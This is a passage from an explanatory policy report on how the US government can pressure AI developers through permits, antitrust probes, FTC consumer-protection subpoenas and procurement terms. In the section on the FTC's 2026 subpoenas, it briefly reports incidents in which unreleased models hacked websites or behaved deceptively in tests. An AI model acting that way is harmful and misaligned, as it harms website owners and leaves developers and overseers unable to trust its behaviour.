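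On 22 December the department suspended the leases of all five large offshore projects then under construction, including these two. This time it cited classified findings on national security and turbines' interference with radar. By early February 2026, judges in separate cases had let all five resume. Some noted that a security concern about operating turbines did not explain why construction had to stop. These were preliminary rulings on who was likely to win. Judge Patti Saris had already struck down the general freeze on wind approvals, because the agencies had given almost no reason for it beyond the President's instruction.

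The administration has had more success with a quieter method, asking judges to send wind farm approvals back to the government for reconsideration. The Justice Department has done this in at least five cases where wind farm opponents had sued to overturn Biden-era approvals. According to Heatmap News' *Did Trump Just Sign Away His War on Offshore Wind?* (2026), judges deferred to the agency and granted the requests for SouthCoast Wind and Atlantic Shores. A request about Revolution Wind was still pending in early December 2026.

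If a federal agency suspended a data centre's permit, the company could use the same arguments as the wind developers, and a half-finished project that loses money every day would help it show urgent harm. But the wind developers already had permits, and they had written orders to challenge. A company still waiting for its data centre's first permit would have to sue over the delay. *How to create real permitting certainty*, from the Washington think tank IFP, describes how agencies can use the application stage to delay and block projects.

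The government also has much less leverage over most data centres than over offshore wind farms, because most data centres don't lease their sites from it. Offshore turbines stand on seabed leased from the Interior Department, which can therefore stop a whole project by itself.

### The permitting law of December 2026

The wind disputes shaped the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which senators introduced on 30 September 2026. Democrats would support the bill only if it limited a president's power to reverse approvals, according to Heatmap News' *What a President Can and Can’t Do Under the Senate Permitting Bill* (2026). When the Justice Department moved to revoke more wind permits in October, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a sponsor, said "this is how you blow up a permitting deal", as DiGangi reported in *DOJ moves to revoke offshore wind permits, potentially threatening Senate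 permitting bill* (2026).

The deal survived, and the Senate passed the bill in November. The House followed on 1 December by 249 votes to 176, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). Trump signed it two days later, according to Portuondo's *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (2026). The package also requires some large computing customers to pay the transmission costs incurred for them, which had depended on promises under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

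The Act's "project certainty" part is meant to protect permits that a company already holds. As introduced, it barred federal agencies from rescinding, terminating or altering those permits, with narrow exceptions. It covered projects of all kinds, so a data centre's gas pipeline would benefit as much as a wind farm. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate has three months to pass permitting reform, GOP negotiator warns*, an earlier House bill had left out decisions made between Trump's inauguration and the bill's enactment, which would have let the administration keep revoking permits in the meantime.

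Courts have not yet settled how far the new protection goes. Legal Planet's *Permit certainty* (2025) found a gap in an earlier bill, which let an agency revoke a permit if a court ordered it to. An administration that dislikes a project can cooperate with opponents who sue over it, as the Justice Department has done with wind farms. Heatmap News reports that some people expect the new law to make this harder. Revolution Wind may be an early test.

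The law gives less protection to a company still waiting for a permit, mainly deadlines that the company can enforce in court. Bookbinder (2026), a critic of the bill, described unusual penalties for missed deadlines in the version that senators introduced. The agency's head could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the agency finished the work, and senior career staff responsible for the review had to spend half their week on it. The Secretary of Defense, whose department includes the Army Corps, was exempt from the travel ban.

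Critics also objected that the protection was too strong. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) warned that the bill had no exception for a permit that a later administration concludes was unlawful. A permit that a company won through an improper bargain might be as well protected as any other. The protection could also make such bargains less attractive to officials, because an agency that cannot revoke a permit has little leverage over a company that breaks the deal.

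## How can antitrust enforcement put pressure on an AI company?

The December permitting law makes a permit harder to revoke, but it doesn't stop the government from investigating the permit holder. The Justice Department and the FTC can open an antitrust investigation without a judge's approval, and the company starts paying for lawyers straight away. The agencies can keep the investigation open for years and drop it without giving reasons.

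### The antitrust laws

The Sherman Act of 1890 has two main prohibitions. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a company cannot break it alone. Courts condemn price-fixing between competitors without asking whether it did any harm. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Section 2 bans winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting rivals out, though a company may have a monopoly that it earned with a better product.

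Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers and share purchases that may substantially lessen competition. Because of the word "may", the antitrust agencies can act on a prediction. In 2026 companies generally had to report deals worth more than about $134 million and then wait, usually for 30 days. The agencies can send a "second request" for more documents and data, and the companies then cannot close the deal until 30 days after both have complied. An agency that still objects has to ask a court to block the deal.

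These rules can apply to investments as well as takeovers. Amazon, for example, invested in Anthropic largely through notes that convert into shares. Buying such notes generally requires no report, but converting them into voting shares can require one.

Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the FTC act against "unfair methods of competition", a term that covers what the Sherman Act forbids and somewhat more, though lawyers dispute how much more. It also gives the FTC a separate consumer protection power to act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which does not require harm to competition.

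States and private parties can also sue under the antitrust laws, so a developer may still end up in court even if it satisfies every federal official. A private plaintiff that wins receives three times its losses.

### What an investigation costs

The Justice Department and the FTC can each send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that requires documents, written answers or testimony. The FTC can also order companies to supply information for a study, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. If a company refuses, the agency needs a court order, but judges seldom deny one. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said an agency may demand information even out of "nothing more than official curiosity", as long as the demand is within its authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry.

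A company under investigation has to preserve its records, pay lawyers to search them and prepare executives to testify. It may also have to warn investors. Microsoft or Google can easily handle all this. A frontier developer that is raising money or preparing to sell shares has more to fear from the uncertainty, because investors cannot tell whether the investigation will end in nothing or in an order to change the business.

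Delay can also make a company abandon a deal. Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion. The FTC sued to stop the purchase in December 2021, and Nvidia gave up two months later, about six months before the trial was due to start, so no court ruled on whether the deal was legal. Arm's owner kept the $1.25 billion that Nvidia had prepaid. British and European regulators had also objected, so the FTC's suit was not the only pressure on Nvidia.

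Some companies make concessions before anyone sues. In July 2024 Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board while regulators in several countries were examining the partnership. Microsoft said it no longer needed the seat because OpenAI's new board had made progress, but giving it up also removed one of the easiest things for a regulator to criticise.

### Where AI companies are exposed

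The FTC's January 2025 report on the cloud providers' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic came from a 6(b) study that began in January 2024. The companies therefore had to give the FTC the confidential terms of their deals a year before the public learned anything from them.

- **Exclusivity:** Some terms limited the developer's freedom to use or sell through other cloud providers. Microsoft, for instance, had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. If such terms shut rival providers out of enough of the market, they could break the Sherman Act.
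- **Control:** The more say a cloud provider has over a developer's decisions, the more its investment resembles a merger.
- **Computing commitments:** Spending much of the investment on the investor's own cloud ties the developer to one supplier, and gives that supplier a large customer that rivals cannot easily win.

In a report on Microsoft, Google and Amazon's partnerships with AI firms, the FTC raised concerns about developers' access to computing resources and the cost of switching to another cloud (Swift, Vasant and Miller, 2025, *Microsoft, Google, Amazon tie-ups with AI firms raise regulatory concerns, FTC says*). Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's press release that the partnerships could also deprive start-ups of key inputs and reveal sensitive information.

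Khan left office within days. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, had agreed with only part of the report, as the title of his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) indicates. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance under the Trump administration was uncertain.

The partnerships have also changed since the study. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, which made the relationship less exclusive, but OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. An agency that wanted to bring a case would need new evidence, though it could use the study to decide where to look.

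#### Microsoft and Nvidia

In June 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department agreed to divide antitrust investigations of the largest AI companies between them. The FTC took Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Justice Department took Nvidia.

The FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft late that year and sent it a demand, hundreds of pages long, for information about its AI business, its security products, and licensing terms that may make it expensive to run Microsoft software on a competitor's cloud. The investigation continued after the change of administration. In February 2026 the FTC was still questioning Microsoft's competitors and had not sued Microsoft.

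The Justice Department looked into complaints that Nvidia made it hard for customers to switch to other chips and penalised those that did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia said it won business on merit, and in September 2024 it said it had not received a subpoena. The department also examined Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a company whose software divides work among AI chips, but Nvidia completed the deal in December 2024. By the end of 2025 the department had not brought a case against Nvidia.

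Neither agency has to announce that it has closed an investigation, so a company may not know for years whether it is still at risk.

#### Google

Of these companies, only Google has lost an antitrust case in which AI became part of the remedy. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The case began in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, but by the time the judge considered remedies, AI chatbots had become the most likely challengers to Google search.

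The September 2025 decision in the Justice Department's search monopoly case against Google also covers AI. Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. It can still pay to be the default, but the judge later limited such contracts to one year. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies that offer search. An OpenAI executive had testified that Google refused to supply search results for ChatGPT, so OpenAI may benefit from the decision even though it was not a party to the case. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department, which had wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, cross-appealed the next month.

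An antitrust case against an investor can also threaten an AI company's finances, even if nobody has accused the company of anything. In the same case, the Justice Department asked the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including a stake in Anthropic worth billions of dollars. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its value and its ability to raise money. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, saying that it could have unintended consequences for AI.

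### The FTC's 2026 subpoenas

The FTC's most direct pressure on frontier developers in 2026 has come from consumer protection law, not antitrust. On 14 October the agency sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed that the demands concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

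The FTC sent large AI companies demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The demands followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

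Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC could, for example, compare what a developer told customers about safety with the developer's own records. The law does not give the agency general power to approve models before release.

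A settlement could affect an AI company's models. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. FTC settlements often last 20 years, and a company that breaks one risks fines.

Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company set out its share offering to investors. Anthropic said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. Curi suggested that the focus on Anthropic appeared to support the company's warning about disproportionate scrutiny. The evidence for this is thin, because OpenAI also received a demand for documents, and the FTC said that people at other AI companies had received demands to testify.

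Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the President's AI task force, which announced in October that companies must report incidents immediately. A developer that reports an incident therefore gives information to a task force whose co-chair can also investigate the developer through the FTC. His two roles alone don't show whether the FTC makes its decisions independently of the White House.

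### Permission to cooperate

The government can also offer AI companies relief from antitrust enforcement. Staff at several frontier developers said in a joint statement in July 2026 that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. But companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act.

When AI companies cooperate on safety, their antitrust risk depends on what they agree to do. Companies that share a method for testing models, or warn each other about a security flaw, can usually defend this under the rule of reason. An agreement to delay new models looks much more like an agreement to limit output, which courts treat harshly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

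Good motives are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to weigh public safety against the loss of competition. AI developers would have the same difficulty if they agreed to slow down and their only justification was safety.

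#### The request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though he did not think officials needed to take part in them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. Their positions are closer than they sound because much safety work is probably legal already, though it is harder to say whether companies could legally agree on the pace of development.

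Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They say that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing Amodei's proposals, and that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

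The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Executives who say in public that they like an idea have not necessarily promised each other anything, and companies are generally free to lobby the government together. The plaintiffs must also show a loss, which could be difficult because it means comparing the products they paid for with better ones that nobody released.

The suit also shows that a waiver from the antitrust agencies would give companies only partial protection. The Justice Department can issue a "business review letter" saying it does not intend to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. Neither stops a state or a subscriber from suing, and only Congress can create a full exemption.

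Amodei's request was poorly received in Washington. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because regulation could also keep new competitors out. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Critics of the companies outside government also objected, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Earlier in the year, however, senators had tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

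#### What the agencies could offer instead

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if the agencies accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, companies would ask them to accept many other social goals too. A third favoured a business review letter but doubted that today's agencies would handle it well. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller says he thinks companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

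The agencies could provide this guidance in their new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew the old ones in December 2024 and were writing replacements in mid-2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include "safe harbors", meaning conduct the agencies promise not to challenge, for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Andreessen Horowitz's *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) supported safe harbors for testing models and sharing information about misuse. But the firm, which invests in AI start-ups, said that companies sharing their plans for future innovation should remain highly suspect. Companies would find it hard to arrange a slowdown without sharing such plans.

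A letter to a particular group of companies gives officials more leverage than published guidelines, which would apply to everyone, because the Justice Department can decline to issue the letter. The department could reasonably ask for a government observer at the companies' meetings to check that nobody discussed prices, but a request for military access to their models would have nothing to do with competition.

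### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 could give companies stronger protection than a letter. The Act is better known for letting the government issue compulsory orders to industry, but this section covers voluntary agreements. The process has four main steps.

1. The President, or an official acting for the President, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.
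2. The government invites companies to negotiate an agreement. An official runs the meetings, and the Justice Department and the FTC monitor them.
3. The official in charge certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
4. The agreement takes effect for up to five years, and the government can renew it.

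A company that follows the agreement has a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including claims by private plaintiffs, but it has to prove that its conduct fell within the agreement. The company loses the defence if its opponent shows that it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

The government has used section 708 to arrange for commercial ships to carry military cargo in an emergency and, in 2020, to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Those agreements helped the government get more of something it needed. An agreement to develop AI more slowly would restrict supply, so officials would have to explain how it served national defence. They might find it easier to justify an agreement to share warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks, or to hold back a dangerous model until the owners of power grids and banks had repaired their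 software.

The government has to start the section 708 process and approve the result, so it would have a lot of influence over the terms. Companies could not use the process to slow down without the President's support, and in September 2026 Trump rejected their calls for regulation.

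## What restrains political use of antitrust?

The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division could refuse a President's request to punish an AI company for criticising the administration, but the President can dismiss that official at will. Commissioners of the FTC, the other federal antitrust agency, had more protection from dismissal until June 2026. The remaining restraints come mostly from the courts, and several help a company only after it has spent a lot of money.

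### Independent commissioners

Congress designed the FTC to have five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from the same party. A President could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner, William Humphrey, over policy differences. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled for the executor. It reasoned that the FTC acted more like a legislature or a court than like part of the executive, so Congress could limit the President's power to remove commissioners.

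President Trump challenged that precedent in March 2025 by dismissing the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC uses executive powers when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues on the government's behalf. He reasoned that the President must be able to control the people who use those powers, and that voters then know whom to blame. Roberts also argued that commissioners who are independent of the President are still subject to politics, because they tend to answer to Congress instead.

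The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, quoted in Axios' *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC* (2026), wrote that a President can now realistically threaten to dismiss a commissioner over a single decision. But the FTC was never as independent as its structure suggested. The law firm Weil's *Same as the Old Boss* notes that the President already chose the chair, who controls much of the agency's daily work and appoints its bureau heads. Andrew Ferguson, the current chair, was calling it the "Trump-Vance FTC" before the Supreme Court's ruling. The ruling may matter more for commissioners who disagree with the chair. In July 2026 the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans, according to Inside Privacy. An AI company that suspects a political motive has therefore lost a likely source of evidence, because there is no Democratic commissioner to read the confidential files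 or publish a dissent.

Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, sees an early effect of the ruling in a policy statement the FTC proposed days later. In it, the FTC argues, as the administration does, that federal consumer protection law can override some state AI laws. But Trump had told the FTC in December 2025 to write such a statement, so it is better evidence of Ferguson's willingness to cooperate than of the ruling's effect.

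Congress could restore some of the FTC's independence by other means. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a supermajority vote, so that the agency could not act without a commissioner from the minority party. The President could still dismiss that commissioner, but that might leave the agency unable to act.

### Proof in court

An agency that wants to block a merger has to convince a judge that the merger is illegal, whatever the President thinks of the company. In October 2016 AT&T agreed to buy Time Warner, the owner of CNN, for about $85 billion. Trump, then a candidate, said his administration would not approve the deal, and as President he often attacked CNN. In November 2017 the Justice Department sued to stop the merger.

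The Justice Department argued that if AT&T, which owned the satellite service DirecTV, merged with Time Warner, it could make rival television distributors pay more for Time Warner's channels. This was a "vertical" merger, between a supplier and a distributor rather than two competitors, and the government had not gone to trial to block one in about 40 years. AT&T suspected that the administration wanted to punish Time Warner's CNN. It claimed selective enforcement, meaning that the government had singled it out for an improper reason, and asked for records of communications between the White House and the department about the merger.

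Selective-enforcement claims rarely succeed. The Supreme Court set the standard in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a criminal case, and courts apply similar tests to civil enforcement. Courts presume that prosecutors act properly. A defendant must show that the government spared others in a similar position and did so for a forbidden reason, such as race or the exercise of a constitutional right. Even to see the government's records, the defendant needs some evidence of both. Judge Richard Leon refused AT&T's request for such records in February 2018 because the company had not shown that the Justice Department had treated it differently from others. The department had challenged other vertical mergers, although those cases had ended in settlements.

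A frontier developer would find this test particularly hard to meet. There are only a few such companies, and their products, investors and cloud contracts all differ, so the government could nearly always give a reason for treating one differently. The best evidence of an improper motive is also likely to be in files the company cannot see.

AT&T won anyway when Leon ruled in June 2018, after a six-week trial, that the government had not proved the merger would harm competition. He let it proceed without conditions, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in February 2019. The next month the New Yorker reported that Trump had told an adviser in 2017 to get the suit filed, though the adviser reportedly did not pass the order on.

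The trial protected AT&T because the government's case was weak, and Leon never had to decide why the department had brought it. A company that had broken antitrust law could lose even if officials had sued it for political reasons. AT&T could also afford to wait the 20 months between agreeing to the deal and completing it.

### The Tunney Act

Many antitrust cases end in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as an order. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, a judge must first decide whether the Justice Department's proposed decree is in the public interest. Congress passed the Act after the Nixon administration settled a merger case with the conglomerate ITT, which allegedly offered to help pay for the Republican convention in return. The Act requires 60 days for public comment. The department must describe the alternatives it considered, and the company must disclose its lobbying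 of federal officials about the settlement.

The Justice Department's settlement with Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) tested the Act severely. In January 2024 HPE agreed to buy Juniper Networks, a rival supplier of wireless networks for large organisations, for $14 billion. The department sued a year later and settled in June 2025, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start.

Twelve states and the District of Columbia joined the case to oppose the settlement, and their lawyers obtained documents and testimony about how it came about. Judge Casey Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized this evidence in the *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). HPE had hired three lobbyists with connections to the administration. Leaders of the Antitrust Division insisted that the merged company sell a whole wireless business, and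 HPE refused. HPE then appealed to more senior officials, who accepted much less. Under the settlement, HPE would sell a product line aimed mainly at smaller businesses, with an estimated 0.1% of the market, and license some of Juniper's AI software to another company.

Roger Alford, a senior official in the division, testified that its head, Gail Slater, had told him that one of the lobbyists had threatened to destroy her job if she did not approve a settlement. William Rinner, who led merger enforcement, had promised in a speech in early June that the division would not use the threat of law enforcement for policy goals beyond the law. By the end of July the department had dismissed both Alford and Rinner for what it called insubordination. Slater left in February 2026.

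Pitts approved the settlement on 12 August 2026, although he found that both sides had broken the Act's disclosure rules. HPE had not disclosed contacts with officials at the CIA, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, and the department had not listed all the remedies it had considered. He excused these failures because the states had since revealed the facts. He also held that he could not reject a settlement solely because of how it was reached.

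His main reason was that even a weak remedy was better than risking none. If he rejected the settlement, the department might lose at trial or drop the case, and HPE could then complete the merger without conditions. The merged company would have about 27% of the market, below the 30% at which courts usually presume harm.

The ruling led legal experts to ask whether the Tunney Act still has any practical force, according to the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026). The Act still has some value as a disclosure law, but disclosure in this case depended on state officials willing to do months of work. The states can also still challenge the merger themselves.

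The same weakness in the Act would matter whether a company was seeking a favour, as HPE was, or resisting a demand, as an AI company might be. HPE offered the department an "Invest in America" plan, which included $70 billion of spending in the United States over five years. The department left the plan out of the decree, and HPE says there was no side deal. Pitts considered the plan irrelevant to his decision because it had nothing to do with wireless networks. If officials traded a lenient settlement for an unrelated promise about an AI model, a judge who never learned of the promise could not weigh it. The Act also doesn't apply when the department closes an investigation without suing.

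### The FTC's order on advertising boycotts

The Tunney Act does not cover the FTC's merger settlements. The FTC invites public comments on them and then approves them itself. In June 2025 it used this procedure to let Omnicom buy Interpublic for about $13.5 billion, combining two of the world's largest advertising companies. In return, Omnicom agreed not to coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Its clients can still choose where their own advertisements appear.

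The FTC defended this condition on competition grounds. The merger would leave fewer large ad-buying agencies, which could make it easier for them to coordinate. The FTC alleged that agencies had already coordinated through trade associations to keep advertising off certain sites, and argued that rivals who jointly refuse to deal with a publisher harm competition whatever their reasons.

Critics answered that the condition had little to do with the usual danger of such a merger, which is that advertisers will pay more for worse service. They also argued that companies have commercial reasons to keep their brands away from extremist content, and that the First Amendment protects political boycotts. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white-owned shops by civil rights campaigners. But in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990),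 it let the FTC act against lawyers who had refused to take cases until they got higher pay. A boycott over a publisher's politics seems closer to the one in *Claiborne*, although advertising agencies are businesses spending their clients' money, not ordinary protesters.

No court has decided whether the Omnicom condition was lawful, because Omnicom accepted it and got its merger. The FTC could apply the same reasoning to AI companies, for example by letting one developer buy another on condition that the merged company never agree with its rivals on which political topics their models will refuse to discuss. That condition would at least concern an agreement between competitors. The FTC would find it much harder to justify on competition grounds making a developer change a usage policy it wrote alone.

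### Media Matters and investigation as retaliation

The FTC also investigated groups it suspected of encouraging advertising boycotts, including Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog. In November 2023 Media Matters had reported that major brands' advertisements were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on Elon Musk's platform X. In May 2025 the FTC sent it a civil investigative demand for its budgets, for studies of online advertising with the data and code behind them, and for all its communications about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

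Media Matters sued in June 2025, claiming that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism. It had unusually good evidence of motive. Ferguson and others had publicly described the investigation in partisan terms, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, and judges had already blocked investigations of the group by the Texas and Missouri attorneys general.

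In August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that the FTC had probably acted out of "retaliatory animus" and barred it from enforcing the demand. In October the appeals court voted two to one against suspending her order. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group, said courts almost never stop an agency before it has tried to enforce its subpoena.

The FTC dropped its demand for data from Media Matters in April 2026, after appeals judges had questioned its lawyer sharply. It told the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reported that the FTC also withdrew demands to two other groups that track misinformation, both of which had sued. Media Matters (2026) says that in May the FTC signed a binding agreement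 never to send it a similar demand.

The case ended without a final appeals court ruling on whether the investigation was unlawful, which makes it a weaker precedent for the next company. Shortly before the agreement, the Supreme Court had ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre in another dispute over a subpoena. Media Matters argued that this decision confirmed its right to sue early (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*).

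A frontier developer could bring the same kind of claim as Media Matters if officials attacked its public statements and then investigated it. The claim would probably be harder to prove. Media Matters publishes research and commentary, but a developer sells a product to millions of people, so the FTC would have ordinary consumer protection reasons to ask about the product's safety.

### What can stop an investigation early

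Officials inside the antitrust agencies are best placed to stop a political investigation before it costs the company anything, but the President can now dismiss the leaders of both agencies. If officials don't stop the investigation, the company's best early protection is a retaliation suit. Media Matters won a court order blocking the FTC's demand for documents about three months after the demand arrived. It hadn't yet had to hand over the documents, but it still had to pay for the lawsuit.

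A company can also ask the FTC to narrow or cancel a demand for documents. If the FTC refuses, the company can withhold them until a court orders it to comply. But a developer that is selling shares might have to tell investors that it is defying a federal investigation.

Tunney Act review and a trial on the merits come long after an investigation begins. By the time AT&T won, it had paid to defend itself through both the investigation and the trial, and a large company generally cannot recover those legal costs. The main federal law that makes the government pay a winning opponent's lawyers excludes businesses worth more than $7 million or with more than 500 employees.

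## What does the government demand in its AI contracts?

A company has to respond to an FTC investigation, but it can generally turn down a government contract. If it wants the business, it has to deal with the government's terms. Since April 2025, the White House, the Pentagon and the government's central purchasing agency have written new terms for AI. Some affect only the product the government uses, while others could change how a developer trains a model that it also sells to other customers.

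### How an agency buys AI

An agency can sign a contract directly with a developer. The Pentagon did this in mid-2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, in contracts worth up to $200 million each. An agency can also get a model through a company it already buys from, such as a cloud provider that offers the model alongside its other services or a defence contractor that builds it into a larger system. Claude reached classified military networks this way, through Amazon's cloud and software from Palantir, a data analysis company.

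The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates deals that the whole government can use. Under its Multiple Award Schedule, it agrees prices and terms with suppliers in advance, and agencies then place orders. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their chatbots for $1, and Google undercut them at 47 cents. These prices were too low for revenue to be the aim, and the developers probably wanted agencies to be used to their products by the time the price went up.

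When GSA changes the catalogue's standard terms, it sends suppliers an amendment. Suppliers would have 60 days to accept the AI terms or risk losing their contracts, according to the law firm Bradley (2026). They can comment on a draft, but they have little chance of negotiating their own version.

An agency also has to authorise a cloud service's security before using it. The FedRAMP programme lets many agencies rely on one review of a service, and the Pentagon adds stricter requirements for its own networks. Authorisation can take months, so a new developer has good reason to sell through a cloud provider that is already authorised. Officials can also speed up the process. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement that slows AI down, except those imposed by statute, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military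 AI in Strategy Document*. Officials can use that power to favour a supplier, much as they can by granting a permit quickly.

When the government ends a contract for its own convenience, it pays for the work done and some of the costs of stopping, but not for the profit the supplier expected to make later. If it ends the contract "for cause", because the supplier broke it, the supplier may owe the government money and find it harder to win other contracts.

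A small contractor may struggle to pass the government's terms down to its own suppliers. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's first draft terms for AI, the company would have been responsible for its AI provider's compliance with every requirement. But the company gets the provider's model through a standard online agreement that it cannot negotiate. A large provider might not change that agreement for one small customer, but would have more reason to if hundreds needed the same change.

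### The White House's rules for buyers

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued two memos on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires them to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a benefit, and to keep people overseeing them. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. They must avoid depending on one supplier, for example by making sure they can move their data elsewhere, and should prefer AI developed and produced in the United States. They must also stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission.

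Many careful customers would ask for similar terms. The ban on training restricts a supplier's other products only in that the supplier cannot use the government's data to improve them.

The President's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". First, a model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty. Second, it must be neutral, so its developer may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

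In the order, Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market, but should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. That distinction is harder to maintain in practice because developers sell much the same model to everyone. A developer can give the government a separate system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question) without affecting other customers. But if it has to retrain the model to satisfy the government, its other customers may get the retrained model too.

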